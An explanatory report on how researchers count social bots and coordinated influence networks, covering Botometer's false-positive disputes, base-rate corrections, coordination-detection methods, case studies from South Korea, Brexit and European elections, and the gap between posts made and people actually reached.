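In the most famous Botometer count, Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara estimated that bots had written about a fifth of the Twitter conversation about the 2016 US presidential election. As Ferrara (2019) explains in *Bots, elections, and social media*, they collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October. Twitter's limits on data requests made it impractical to test every account, so they tested the 50,000 most active, which had written over 12.6 million of the tweets. Botometer scored 7,183 of these accounts above 0.5, and those accounts had written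 2.33 million tweets.

That is 18.5 per cent of the tweets from the accounts tested, but only 11 per cent of all 20.7 million. The estimate of a fifth holds for the whole conversation only if bots wrote the same share of the tweets from the 2.7 million accounts the researchers did not test. It also depends on Botometer having classified the 7,183 accounts correctly.

### The base-rate problem

A fairly accurate program can still give a very inaccurate count, because humans usually outnumber bots. Take a debate with 100,000 accounts, of which 5,000, or 5 per cent, are bots. A program catches 80 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the humans:

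| | Accounts | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Humans | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 13,500 |

The program flags 13.5 per cent of accounts as bots, nearly three times the true figure. Seven in ten of the flagged accounts belong to people, so any description of what "the bots" said or whom they supported would mostly describe people. If the debate had contained no bots at all, the program would still have flagged 10 per cent of the accounts.

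If the error rates are known, it is easy to correct the total. The share of accounts flagged is made up of the bots that the program catches and the humans that it flags by mistake:

apparent rate = (true rate × detection rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-positive rate)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction adjusts only the total and can't identify which of the 13,500 accounts are the 4,000 bots.

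A small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the true rate is 10 per cent but the researchers assume 8, they will estimate that 7.6 per cent of accounts are bots, instead of the correct 5. If they assume 12, they will get 2.2 per cent, and any assumed rate above 13.5 per cent gives a negative number of bots. Errors in the detection rate matter less. Assuming 70 or 90 per cent instead of the true 80 changes the estimate only to 5.8 or 4.4 per cent.

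Both rates have to hold for the accounts in the debate being studied. A developer can report how often the program was wrong about its own test accounts, but the people arguing about a referendum may tweet in another language or tweet very rarely.

### The false-positive dispute

In April 2018 Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on the accounts of members of the US Congress, and with the usual threshold of 0.5 it labelled 47 per cent of them as bots. In May 2019 it labelled only 0.4 per cent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the drop doesn't show that Botometer had become better at recognising other human accounts.

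Botometer's error rates for other groups of people in May 2019 were much higher than 0.4 per cent. The last column of this table applies each group's error rate to an invented debate in which Botometer flagged 20 per cent of the accounts. The calculation assumes that it caught 64 per cent of the bots, as it did with a list of known bots from *New Scientist*.

| Group of people | Share that Botometer called bots | True share of bots in the invented debate |
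|---|---|---|
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Nobel laureates | 12% | 15.4% |
| Female directors | 14% | 12.0% |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| Staff of UN Women | 21.9% | below zero |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% | below zero |

The same 20 per cent could therefore mean that almost a fifth of the accounts were bots, or that hardly any were. There is no good way to tell which of these groups, if any, resembles the people in a real debate.

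Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object to testing a program on public figures, because public figures don't represent ordinary users and media teams often run their accounts. That is a fair criticism of the Congress test, but Gallwitz and Kreil also examined two published studies of much larger and more ordinary groups.

Keller and Klinger, using a strict Botometer threshold of 0.76, reported that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent during the 2017 federal election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise in May 2019 with the same threshold and 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once. Botometer scored 270,572 of them, or 51.8 per cent, above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the share would have been 67 per cent.

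It is very unlikely that most of the parties' followers were bots. Part of the jump may have come from changes to the program, and part from people who had stopped tweeting since the election, because inactivity tended to raise an account's score. Whatever the cause, a threshold that gives 9.9 per cent in one study and 51.8 per cent in another is not a stable measure of the share of bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th by hand, 109 in all. They read the tweets and conversations, looked for odd timing, and checked which apps had sent recent posts. They considered none of the accounts bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Others had been silent for months or years. A local branch of the conservative CDU had probably scored highly because it shared its Facebook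 and Instagram posts on Twitter, and six people had posted at least once through a mobile game.

In the second study, which concerned tweets about vaccines, Dunn and colleagues counted 197,971 accounts as bots and gave Gallwitz and Kreil the list. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of these accounts, 11 of which no longer existed. Another 116 showed no sign of automation, and many of these belonged to doctors, researchers and health organisations. At least two had entered the study because they retweeted an appeal that contained the word "vaccinations" but was seeking a blood donor for a sick dog. The remaining five used some automation, for purposes such as listing job vacancies, and none of them spread claims against vaccines.

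These checks are strong evidence that most of the accounts the two studies called bots belonged to people. They are weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that the best guess for the number of social bots following German parties was zero. Finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.7 per cent, or about 7,300 of the flagged accounts. Some of the 11 missing accounts in the vaccine study could also have been bots that Twitter had removed.

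Gallwitz and Kreil did not check the accounts that Botometer had rated as human. They assumed that Botometer was no worse than chance, so if the flagged group contained no bots, the rest probably didn't either. That assumption can fail when operators disguise their accounts well, and Botometer later rated nearly all of the fox8 botnet as human. The two critics also wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, but the Clemson network, found since then, contains several hundred.

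### What a strict threshold does

A researcher might raise the threshold to reduce false positives. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the effect of doing this on accounts that were mostly easy for a person to classify, such as members of the German and US parliaments and self-declared bots. They also included a set of accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled and used in training. They recorded the scores of 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

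Across all the accounts, Botometer had an 85 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. The figure was 93 per cent when the humans were US politicians, but 76 per cent when German politicians were compared with German-language bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then adjusted the mix so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots, and applied the threshold of 0.76. In the full set, the program missed about 80 per cent of the bots, and 59 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots, while the rest were people. Even counting those people, it would have flagged only about 5 per cent of all accounts, far below the actual 15 per cent. In a test with German politicians and mostly English-language bots, the program missed about 90 per cent of the bots, and only 24 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots.

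The last pair of figures implies a detection rate of about 10 per cent and a false-positive rate of between 5 and 6 per cent. With these rates, the correction would change Keller and Klinger's 7.1 and 9.9 per cent to about a third and almost 100 per cent, which is absurd. When a program flags bots only slightly more often than it flags people, the formula's denominator is close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors.

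The scores also drifted. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the bots in the largest self-declared group and 7 per cent of the German politicians crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once. Two teams that collected scores a month apart could therefore get different lists of bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have been using automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 who had scored above the threshold and found one who might qualify, because her Facebook posts automatically appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that the next version of Botometer performed better, and still thought the program was a useful first step before a person looked at the accounts.

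### Training labels and built-in results

Some of Botometer's errors come from its training data. Gallwitz and Kreil found that the largest group of "bots" in that data came from a study of spammy accounts in 2009 and 2010, which called them "content polluters" and did not claim that they were automated. Other accounts were labelled as bots because they took part in "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to gain followers. Labellers' expectations also affect their decisions, and Gallwitz and Kreil cite an experiment showing that people are more likely to judge an account to be a bot if they oppose its politics.

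In 2023 Chris Hays and colleagues also found that very simple classifiers, using only a few features, could separate bots from humans in several of the public datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. This suggests that the way the datasets were compiled made the task easy. If a team takes its human examples from verified accounts, for instance, a program can score well by looking for the verification badge and then fail on unverified accounts.

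Cresci and colleagues answer that such quirks are unavoidable. The bots in a botnet resemble one another because one operator made them for one purpose, and nobody can draw a random sample of all bots when some are still undetected. This is a good defence of the people who compiled the datasets, but it also explains why a program's high accuracy on known botnets is a poor guide to how well it will detect the next one.

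The choice of threshold can also determine how many bots a study finds. Gallwitz and Kreil call the usual method circular, because researchers can choose a low threshold if they expect many bots and a high one if they expect few. In *Brexit and Bots*, Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021) studied more than 10 million tweets about Brexit around Britain's general election of December 2019, and set the threshold so that the 7 per cent of users with the highest scores would count as bots. The overall share of bots in their data therefore largely reflects that choice.

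Bruno and colleagues were more interested in how the share changed. It was around 2 per cent in the first weeks, climbed steeply after 6 December and reached 11 per cent on election day. A fixed threshold can't produce such a rise by itself, but a change in which people were tweeting could. The number of people tweeting about Brexit rose from around 50,000 on the quietest days to 350,000 on election day, and the "bots" that arrived late tweeted less than the earlier ones. An influx of people who rarely use Twitter might produce a similar pattern, since Botometer often mistakes them for bots.

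### The developers' wider reply

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, by Cresci and colleagues, is the fullest reply to these criticisms. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote it, helped to build Botometer. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Cresci and colleagues count any wholly or partly automated account as a bot, which includes the CDU branch's account. Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for accounts that also pretend to be human in order to manipulate opinion, and they classed news feeds and people who cross-post from other sites as human.

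Even if the CDU branch, the six game players and another user who shared Instagram posts all counted as bots, about 100 of the 109 accounts would still be false positives.

Cresci and colleagues make a stronger case against the claim that the whole field is flawed. Gallwitz and Kreil tested a single program that judges one account at a time, whereas many newer methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Cresci and colleagues also list successes, including malicious accounts that platforms removed after researchers identified them. They agree that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and point to warnings about its limits going back to 2013.

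The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the same tool. In the worked example, a list on which three in ten accounts are bots would be a good starting point for an investigator, who can check each account and remove those that aren't bots. Without those checks, the list is useless as a count of bots, and most of the headlines about elections came from counts.

### What remains usable in 2026

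Outsiders can no longer repeat the studies of 2016 to 2020 in the same way. In March 2023 Twitter began charging for data that had been free or nearly free, and that Botometer had relied on for every score. An opinion article in The Hill put the price of comparable access at up to $42,000 a month.

Since June 2024, Botometer has run as an archive called Botometer X. OSoMe's *botometer*, the documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, explains that the archive's scores were calculated in advance from data collected before June 2023. The archive is still useful for re-examining old debates, but it has no scores for accounts created for the 2026 US midterms, and if an account has changed hands since 2023, its score describes the previous owner. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that users can calculate new scores if they provide the data themselves, so researchers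 starting a new study first have to pay for the data or find another way to collect it.

The features have also become less useful. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, first published in 2023, Ferrara warned that methods relying on language would struggle to tell a model's text from a person's. The fox8 accounts soon confirmed this. Programs can still learn from timing, profiles and connections, but operators can change those too.

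Training a program on the debate being studied helps a great deal, as it did in the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide by members of the Botometer team, advises researchers who need high accuracy to label some of the bots and humans in that debate and train the program on them, but says this will often be impractical.

Researchers who want a total can also measure the program's mistakes directly by labelling accounts by hand. They need to check random samples of both the accounts it flagged and those it passed. In the example of 100,000 accounts, the program flagged 13,500 and passed 86,500, and 1,000 of those it passed were bots. If researchers examined 300 accounts from each group and found 89 bots among the flagged accounts and three among the rest, they would estimate about 4,000 bots in the first group and 865 in the second. Together these make up 4.9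 per cent of all accounts, which is close to the true share.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the accounts that the program did not flag. Three bots in a sample of 300 is compatible with anything from about 200 to 2,500 bots among the 86,500 accounts, so a study that checks only flagged accounts can miss a large part of the total. Narrowing that range requires labelling thousands more accounts by hand.

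Cresci and colleagues recommend that several people label each account independently, using published criteria, and that researchers report how the result changes with the threshold. Like Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, they also want researchers to share the list of accounts so that others can examine them. Gallwitz and Kreil found that researchers rarely do this. They obtained the raw data for only one peer-reviewed study, and they asked Keller and Klinger for a single credible example of a bot but did not get one.

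Even careful labellers depend on what they can see in one profile. They would probably have taken a fox8 account for a human if it had not accidentally posted a ChatGPT refusal.

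## Finding accounts that act together, and who runs them

A program that scores accounts one at a time can miss a network such as fox8, whose accounts each looked human but were suspiciously alike. Many researchers therefore now look for groups of accounts that behave as though someone is directing them, instead of asking whether a particular account is a bot.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) used shared Twitter handles as evidence of coordination in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. Anyone can change their handle, but accounts that pass the same handles around are unlikely to be doing so by chance. The researchers found six accounts that shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and apparently posed as fundraisers for both sides.

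Looking for coordination also catches people who run fake accounts by hand. Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores in three of their five case studies, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human. Human staff were also behind many of the eight astroturfing campaigns that Stier, Keller and colleagues examined in *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*.

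### How the comparison works

The usual method has six steps:

1. Choose something that independent people would be unlikely to have in common, such as the posts they repost, the links they share or the times at which they post, and record it for every account.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group, Pacheco and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than ten reposts.
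3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest ties. The White Helmets study kept the top 0.5 per cent.
6. Group the accounts that these ties connect, and read what they posted.

The most common measure in step 4 is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for two accounts with nothing in common to 1 for two with identical records. Before any weighting, it is the number of items the accounts have in common divided by the square root of the product of their total item counts. If two accounts each repost 50 items and have 40 in common, their similarity is 40 ÷ √(50 × 50) = 0.8. If two ordinary supporters of the same party also repost 50 items each but have only five in common, their similarity is 0.1.

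Weighting can change these numbers a great deal. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, weight each item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. In a debate with 10,000 accounts, a post that 5,000 of them reposted has a weight of 1.1, and one that ten of them reposted has a weight of 6.9. If the 40 items that the first pair shared had the lower weight, and the ten that each account reposted separately had the higher one, the pair's similarity would fall from 0.8 to 0.09. If all the items were equally rare, it would stay at 0.8.

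Very active accounts cause a further problem, because two people who post constantly will share many of the same items by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore estimate how similar each pair would be if the same items were distributed among the accounts at random, with each account as active and each item roughly as popular as before. They make 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels and count how often the similarity is at least as high as the one they observed.

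In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced that much similarity less than 1 per cent of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier pair. A fixed threshold would have treated the two pairs alike. Even a 1 per cent result is weak evidence about a single pair, since the researchers looked at roughly 800,000 pairs and chance could produce thousands of such results.

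Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that Twitter had identified, mixed with ordinary accounts that discussed similar topics. The best version averaged about 0.75 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. About half of the operations' accounts were too inactive to be included in the test.

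Researchers also have to decide which behaviour to compare, because even a sophisticated calculation will miss an operation that avoids the chosen behaviour. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, lists studies that used reposts, links, mentions, follows and the music in videos. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) adds very fast reposts and texts with similar meanings.

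### Fans and activists

Accounts can be coordinated, in some sense, without being fake. Supporters of a party follow the same politicians, read the same news and repost the same jokes. Some use a campaign's suggested wording, or a newspaper's "share" button, which gives everyone the same text. A party can also ask its members to post at a set time.

Around the 2018 US midterms, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day contained 404 accounts. They had all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent tweets to the president on its users' behalf when someone died from gun violence. These posts were automated and coordinated, but that doesn't mean the accounts were fake.

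The White Helmets study found one cluster that supported the group and another that opposed it. A study of images from the Hong Kong protests also found clusters on both sides. The method identifies similar behaviour, but Pacheco and colleagues state that it can't show whether the people involved are honest.

Looking for coordination only among the most active users makes false alarms more likely. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) examined the top 1 per cent of reposters in the debate about Britain's 2019 general election, 10,782 accounts that had produced 44 per cent of all the reposts. It found several coordinated communities among them but treated coordination as a matter of degree, which is sensible because the group must have included many committed activists.

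Researchers can reduce false alarms by keeping fewer ties between accounts. To do this, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) removed weak ties and accounts on the edge of the network. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined five kinds of similarity and focused on 11 clusters totalling 542 accounts, or 1.1 per cent of the 49,333 accounts that had any similarity to another. It describes the clusters only as possible campaigns "or factions". The 1.1 per cent depends heavily on the researchers' thresholds, so it does not measure how many accounts were fake.

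### South Korea's intelligence service, 2012

Researchers can rarely check their clusters against a list of accounts that an operation ran, but South Korean court records provided one. On 11 December 2012, just before a presidential election, an opposition politician found an agent of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) working in a secret office. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors recovered emails containing account names, passwords and instructions. NIS agents had been promoting the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, who won.

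The court published 1,008 account names, which belonged to 716 accounts because some accounts had changed names. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020) found 702 of these accounts in a 10 per cent sample of tweets from June to December 2012.

The accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users tweeted more. They nearly stopped after the discovery, just as public interest in the election was peaking. Of their approximately 100,000 original tweets in the sample, about 45,000 had the same text as a tweet from another NIS account. More than half of these matches appeared in the same second, which suggests software, and over 85 per cent within a minute. Court documents confirmed that some agents used TweetDeck to control several accounts, while others seem to have pasted the text in by hand.

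Keller and colleagues explain this carelessness with principal-agent theory, which deals with people who work for someone with different goals. The agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained. Their superiors could easily count tweets, but judging whether each persona was convincing would have taken much longer, so the agents had little reason to make their personas convincing. The theory suggests that other paid operations will leave similar traces, though matching text is probably a weaker clue now that language models can reword every post.

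The researchers then used three rules to look for accounts that the court had missed:

| Rule | Suspects found |
|---|---|
| More than half of the account's reposts came from known or suspected NIS accounts | 204 |
| The account belonged to a cluster, including known NIS accounts, that posted the same text within a minute | 662 |
| The account belonged to a cluster, including known NIS accounts, that reposted the same tweet within a minute | 440 |

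Many accounts met more than one rule, and the total was 834, though the paper's introduction gives 921. The suspects also posted during office hours, used similar keywords to the known accounts and had often joined Twitter at about the same times. When the researchers checked later, fewer than 10 per cent of the suspects were still active, compared with 40 per cent of a random sample of users.

This is good evidence that many of the suspects belonged to the campaign, but not that all of them did. Most of the 662 came from a single cluster of 730 accounts, of which the court had confirmed only 68. An account could enter the cluster through its ties to one other member. The rule about reposts could also flag a real voter who had come to like the NIS accounts. Keller and colleagues warn that such mistakes make a campaign look larger and less influential than it was, because people the campaign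 persuaded are counted as its staff.

The estimated size of the campaign depends heavily on whether the suspected accounts were part of it. The researchers calculated that the campaign could have posted more than seven million original tweets, but about six million of these came from the suspects. They found little sign that it influenced discussion on Twitter, with or without the suspects. About 40 per cent of the confirmed accounts' reposts came from other confirmed accounts.

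### The Brexit botnet

Accounts that disappear after a vote look suspicious, and the best-known claim about bots in the Brexit referendum concerns such accounts. Marco Bastos and Dan Mercea reported in 2017 that 13,493 accounts had tweeted about the referendum and vanished soon afterwards. According to the summary of their finding in *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (Llewellyn, Cram and colleagues, 2018), these accounts were bots that amplified material written by people.

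An account can disappear because its operator has finished with it, but also because Twitter has suspended it for commercial spam or its owner has lost interest. In the South Korean study, users had deactivated 37.5 per cent of the random sample by the time the researchers checked. That was after several years, so the figure can't be applied to the weeks after the referendum, but even a much lower rate could account for many disappearances. If 700,000 accounts had taken part in a debate and 2 per cent of them closed for ordinary reasons, 14,000 would disappear. A useful comparison would be the rate at which accounts that tweeted about something else, such as football, disappeared over the same period.

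Disappearing at about the same time also does not show that the accounts had one owner. Bastos and Mercea also studied how the accounts reposted people and one another. This is better evidence of coordination, but it supports the existence of coordinated groups within the 13,493 accounts more than a single botnet of that size. In South Korea, by contrast, emails and passwords connected the accounts to the agents before anyone looked at which accounts had closed.

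The 13,493 accounts are also not evidence of Russian involvement. To investigate that question, Llewellyn and colleagues separately searched more than 70 million tweets about Brexit and related subjects for 2,752 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They found 419 of these accounts, which had posted 3,485 of the tweets, or about one in 20,000. On referendum day the accounts posted 389 tweets, all but 11 of them reposts.

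These numbers are minimums, because Twitter compiled its list while investigating the American election, and the researchers had to delete tweets from their archive when Twitter asked. But the evidence about who ran these 419 accounts is much stronger than for the 13,493, so it would be a mistake to combine the two findings into a Russian botnet of more than 13,000 accounts.

### Evidence about who is responsible

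An investigator who has found a network still has to identify its operator, who controls the accounts, and its client, who pays for the work. They may be the same, as in South Korea, or they may be a contractor in one country and a customer in another. Different kinds of evidence help with each:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked internal documents | Targets, staff, orders and sometimes the client | The leak may be selective or forged, and contractors exaggerate their success |
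| Indictments | Links between people, companies and accounts, using records that only investigators can obtain | They are accusations until a court has tested them |
| Payment records | Who paid the operator | They are rarely public, and the money may pass through intermediaries |
| Domain registrations | That one person or company set up several websites | Names can be false, and the buyer may be a contractor |
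| Location labels | Roughly where an account's user or connection is | A user can disguise the connection, and the client may be somewhere else |

*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) draws on more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind Doppelgänger. Documents like these are strong evidence of what a company planned and whom it worked for, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a contractor seeking another contract has reason to exaggerate its results.

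Prosecutors can demand bank and server records, but many of the people they accuse never stand trial. In 2018 a US grand jury indicted the Internet Research Agency, but in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against two companies accused of funding it before the case went to trial. Evidence that a court has accepted at trial is stronger than an untested accusation. Prosecutors strongly suspected another 400 accounts in the South Korean case, but the judge refused to admit their tweets, so the published list is probably incomplete but fairly reliable.

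Payment records are the most direct evidence of who commissioned an operation. They are especially useful when the operation hires real people, because a recruit may know who paid them. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes a Russia-linked operation before Moldova's 2025 election in which "curators" managed recruits called "InfoLeaders", using at least 173 TikTok, 59 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts. Even in this operation, the person paying a recruit could have been an intermediary, and investigators would have to trace the money further to find its source.

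Domain registrations helped to connect fox8's three websites to one another, and they did the same for Doppelgänger's fake newspapers. These records are good evidence of a shared operator when the dates, servers and designs all match, but they are unlikely to include the client's name.

Users can type any location they like into their profiles. Of the 267 Internet Research Agency accounts that tweeted directly about Brexit, 154 claimed to be in the United States and three in Russia. X's own location label is harder to fake but often incomplete. It may give a region such as "Africa" instead of a country, or be blank because the user locked the account or connected through the website.

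### One network and three elections

A network that appeared before three European elections shows why identifying the operator and identifying the client require separate evidence. In October 2025, around the Dutch parliamentary election, the broadcaster RTL and Trollrensics, a Dutch company that investigates fake accounts, identified more than 550 fake accounts on X, at least 225 of them traceable to Nigeria. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) reports that the accounts produced over 23,000 posts, mostly reposts of Dutch political content. Forum for Democracy, a far-right party, benefited most. The accounts also followed small, very active political accounts in large numbers, possibly to make X's recommendation system treat them as popular.

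Some of the same accounts were following Hungarian users before Hungary's April 2026 election. Trollrensics examined 21 Hungarian accounts that supported Prime Minister Viktor Orbán or Russia and found that each had followers in Nigeria. It counted 1,770 followers with African or Asian location labels, including 1,040 in Nigeria. Those 1,770 were at most about 8 per cent of the 21 accounts' roughly 22,000 followers.

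There is good evidence that some groups of accounts are under shared control. Twenty accounts labelled as being in Hong Kong had the same biography, including a Chinese full stop at the end of an English sentence. All of them joined between March and September 2025, and none had posted. Several accounts using the name Laurine Hayven appeared in both the Dutch and the Hungarian investigations.

Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa emphasise that about 3,700 people or bots followed at least two of the 21 Hungarian accounts, but supporters of Orbán would naturally follow several accounts that praised him. Only 172 of these shared followers appear in the published list of West African and Asian locations. The figures for how many followed at least ten of the accounts are also inconsistent: one table gives 155, the figures in another add up to 131, and the text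 gives 30.

The two researchers also think that many followers who appeared to be American Trump supporters were probably part of the Nigerian network. They may be right, but this means trusting X's location labels for accounts placed in Nigeria while doubting them for accounts placed in the United States. Real Americans who admire Orbán might follow the same accounts.

Many of the Nigerian accounts impersonated celebrities, including Elon Musk, his mother and several musicians. Scammers also use such identities, and they can find victims by following thousands of strangers. To tell a scam from a political operation, investigators could check whether the accounts also followed Hungarians who never posted about politics.

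By September 2026 the network had apparently turned to Sweden. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, an investigation by Trollrensics and the non-profit Alliance4Europe found 8,505 accounts based in Benin that matched the network's pattern. Most followed only or almost only Swedish users. Some had already appeared in Trollrensics' monitoring of Dutch politics in 2024. Extrapolating from his work in other countries, Robert van der Noordaa of Trollrensics estimated that the whole network had at least 80,000 accounts.

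The investigators thought the evidence pointed to a commercial service, "guns for hire", that anyone could use, and they did not blame the governments of Benin or Nigeria. Nordlund (2026), in *Tusentals trollkonton i Afrika försöker påverka valet*, reports that van der Noordaa called the operators mercenaries and thought they were probably paid with Russian money. The accounts mostly followed right-wing Swedes, but also some on the left.

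The main evidence for a Russian client is whom the accounts promoted and earlier links between Russia and West African troll farms. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa report that several independent experts considered Russian involvement in the Dutch campaign probable, while the Dutch intelligence service AIVD said it had no evidence of a large state-sponsored campaign aimed at the Netherlands. Both could be right, because AIVD's statement doesn't rule out a small Russian contract. But the client could also have been a domestic activist or the owners of the accounts that gained followers. The reappearance of accounts in three countries suggests a common operator or supplier, who may have had a different client each time.

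Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026) reports that the centre-left opposition took a narrow preliminary lead. That result doesn't identify the client or show that the campaign failed, because nobody knows what the client wanted or how the vote would have gone without the campaign.

### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, the country's main search company. Within a day of the last strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet. Six of the most popular posts together received 6.3 million views. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also repeated the claim, according to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026).

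The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. The fall was real, but most of that traffic came from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, as Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains. The chart did not measure social media posts. One version, seen 674,000 times, had a Reform UK logo beside the chart, although the data had nothing to do with the party.

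Graphika, a company that maps online communities, checked the claim by counting posts. On Sunday 11 October, accounts in the AfD-related communities it follows posted 40,365 times, down from 42,040 the Sunday before. The number of active accounts fell from 1,037 to 1,022. The 4 per cent fall in posts was unremarkable, because the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent in the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

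Graphika found the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities. These declines still don't establish the claim, because the strikes disrupted services that ordinary Russians use, and real people may have posted less.

Graphika's counts are strong evidence against a collapse, but they don't rule out that some Russian accounts went quiet. If a dozen fake accounts had stopped posting in a community of a thousand, normal variation could have hidden the change. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine*, also found the viral charts misleading but said the strikes could still have consequences. A direct test would compare activity before, during and after the outage for accounts that a platform had already tied to Russia.

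Even that test might not find much, because many networks serving the Kremlin operate outside Russia, as Deilmann (2026) points out in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*. If Russian money did pay for the accounts in Benin, their operators could have kept working while Yandex was offline.

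## Measuring how many real people the posts reached

The suspicious accounts in Benin could have reached a large share of Swedish voters or hardly any. Outsiders can count accounts and posts fairly easily, but to count readers they usually need records that only the platform holds. As a result, people often report whatever number is available as "reach".

### Five quantities that people confuse

In the invented harbour referendum, suspected bots wrote a fifth of the posts. If each of their posts appeared on a screen 10 times on average, and each human post 200 times, the 200 bot posts in every 1,000 would get 2,000 views and the 800 human posts would get 160,000. The bots' share of the views would be only about 1.2 per cent.

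Those 2,000 views would not mean 2,000 readers either. The table adds some more invented figures for the same 200 posts:

| Quantity | What it counts | Figure for the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Posts made | Everything the accounts published | 200 |
| Potential audience | The accounts' follower counts, added together | 50,000 |
| Views | Times that a post appeared on a screen | 2,000 |
| Distinct people exposed | Real people who had at least one of the posts shown to them | 600 |
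| Engagement by real people | Likes, replies and reposts from genuine users | 4 |

The potential audience is usually far higher than the number of real people reached, because it includes fake followers and people who weren't online, and counts a person ten times if they follow ten of the bots. It can also be too low, as it was for the Clemson network, whose typical reply got more views than its author had followers.

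In the example, other bots supplied 500 of the 2,000 views, and the 600 real people saw the posts an average of two and a half times each. Of the 30 visible reactions, 26 came from the network itself. A journalist could truthfully report a potential audience of 50,000, which would make a better headline, or an actual audience of 600.

None of the five quantities measures attention, and platforms define a view broadly. X counts a view whenever a logged-in user has a post on screen, and it can count the same person, including the post's author, more than once. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time one of its short videos, called Shorts, starts to play. *Samay Raina rants about YouTube's new update* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports an Indian comedian's complaint that YouTube was counting clicks as views, leaving videos with high view counts and low engagement. View counts may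 therefore not be comparable between platforms, or between years on the same platform.

Researchers sometimes confuse how much was posted with how much was seen. In *Social Media, News and Political Information during the US Election* (2017), Howard, Kollanyi and colleagues classified links in election tweets posted from 1 to 11 November 2016 by accounts that gave an American location. They found 259,342 links to junk news, WikiLeaks or Russian sources, and 256,752 to professional news. Their abstract concludes that Twitter users "got more" of the first kind, but the data recorded only what accounts posted. If links to professional news averaged just over 1 per cent more views than links of the first kind, users would have seen more professional news.

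The same paper describes many swing states as "getting highly concentrated doses" of polarising content. Its index compares each state's share of links to this content with its share of political tweets, on a logarithmic scale where zero is the national average. The swing states averaged +0.05, or about 5 per cent more of these links than their volume of political tweets would predict, which is a small difference even if people had read every link.

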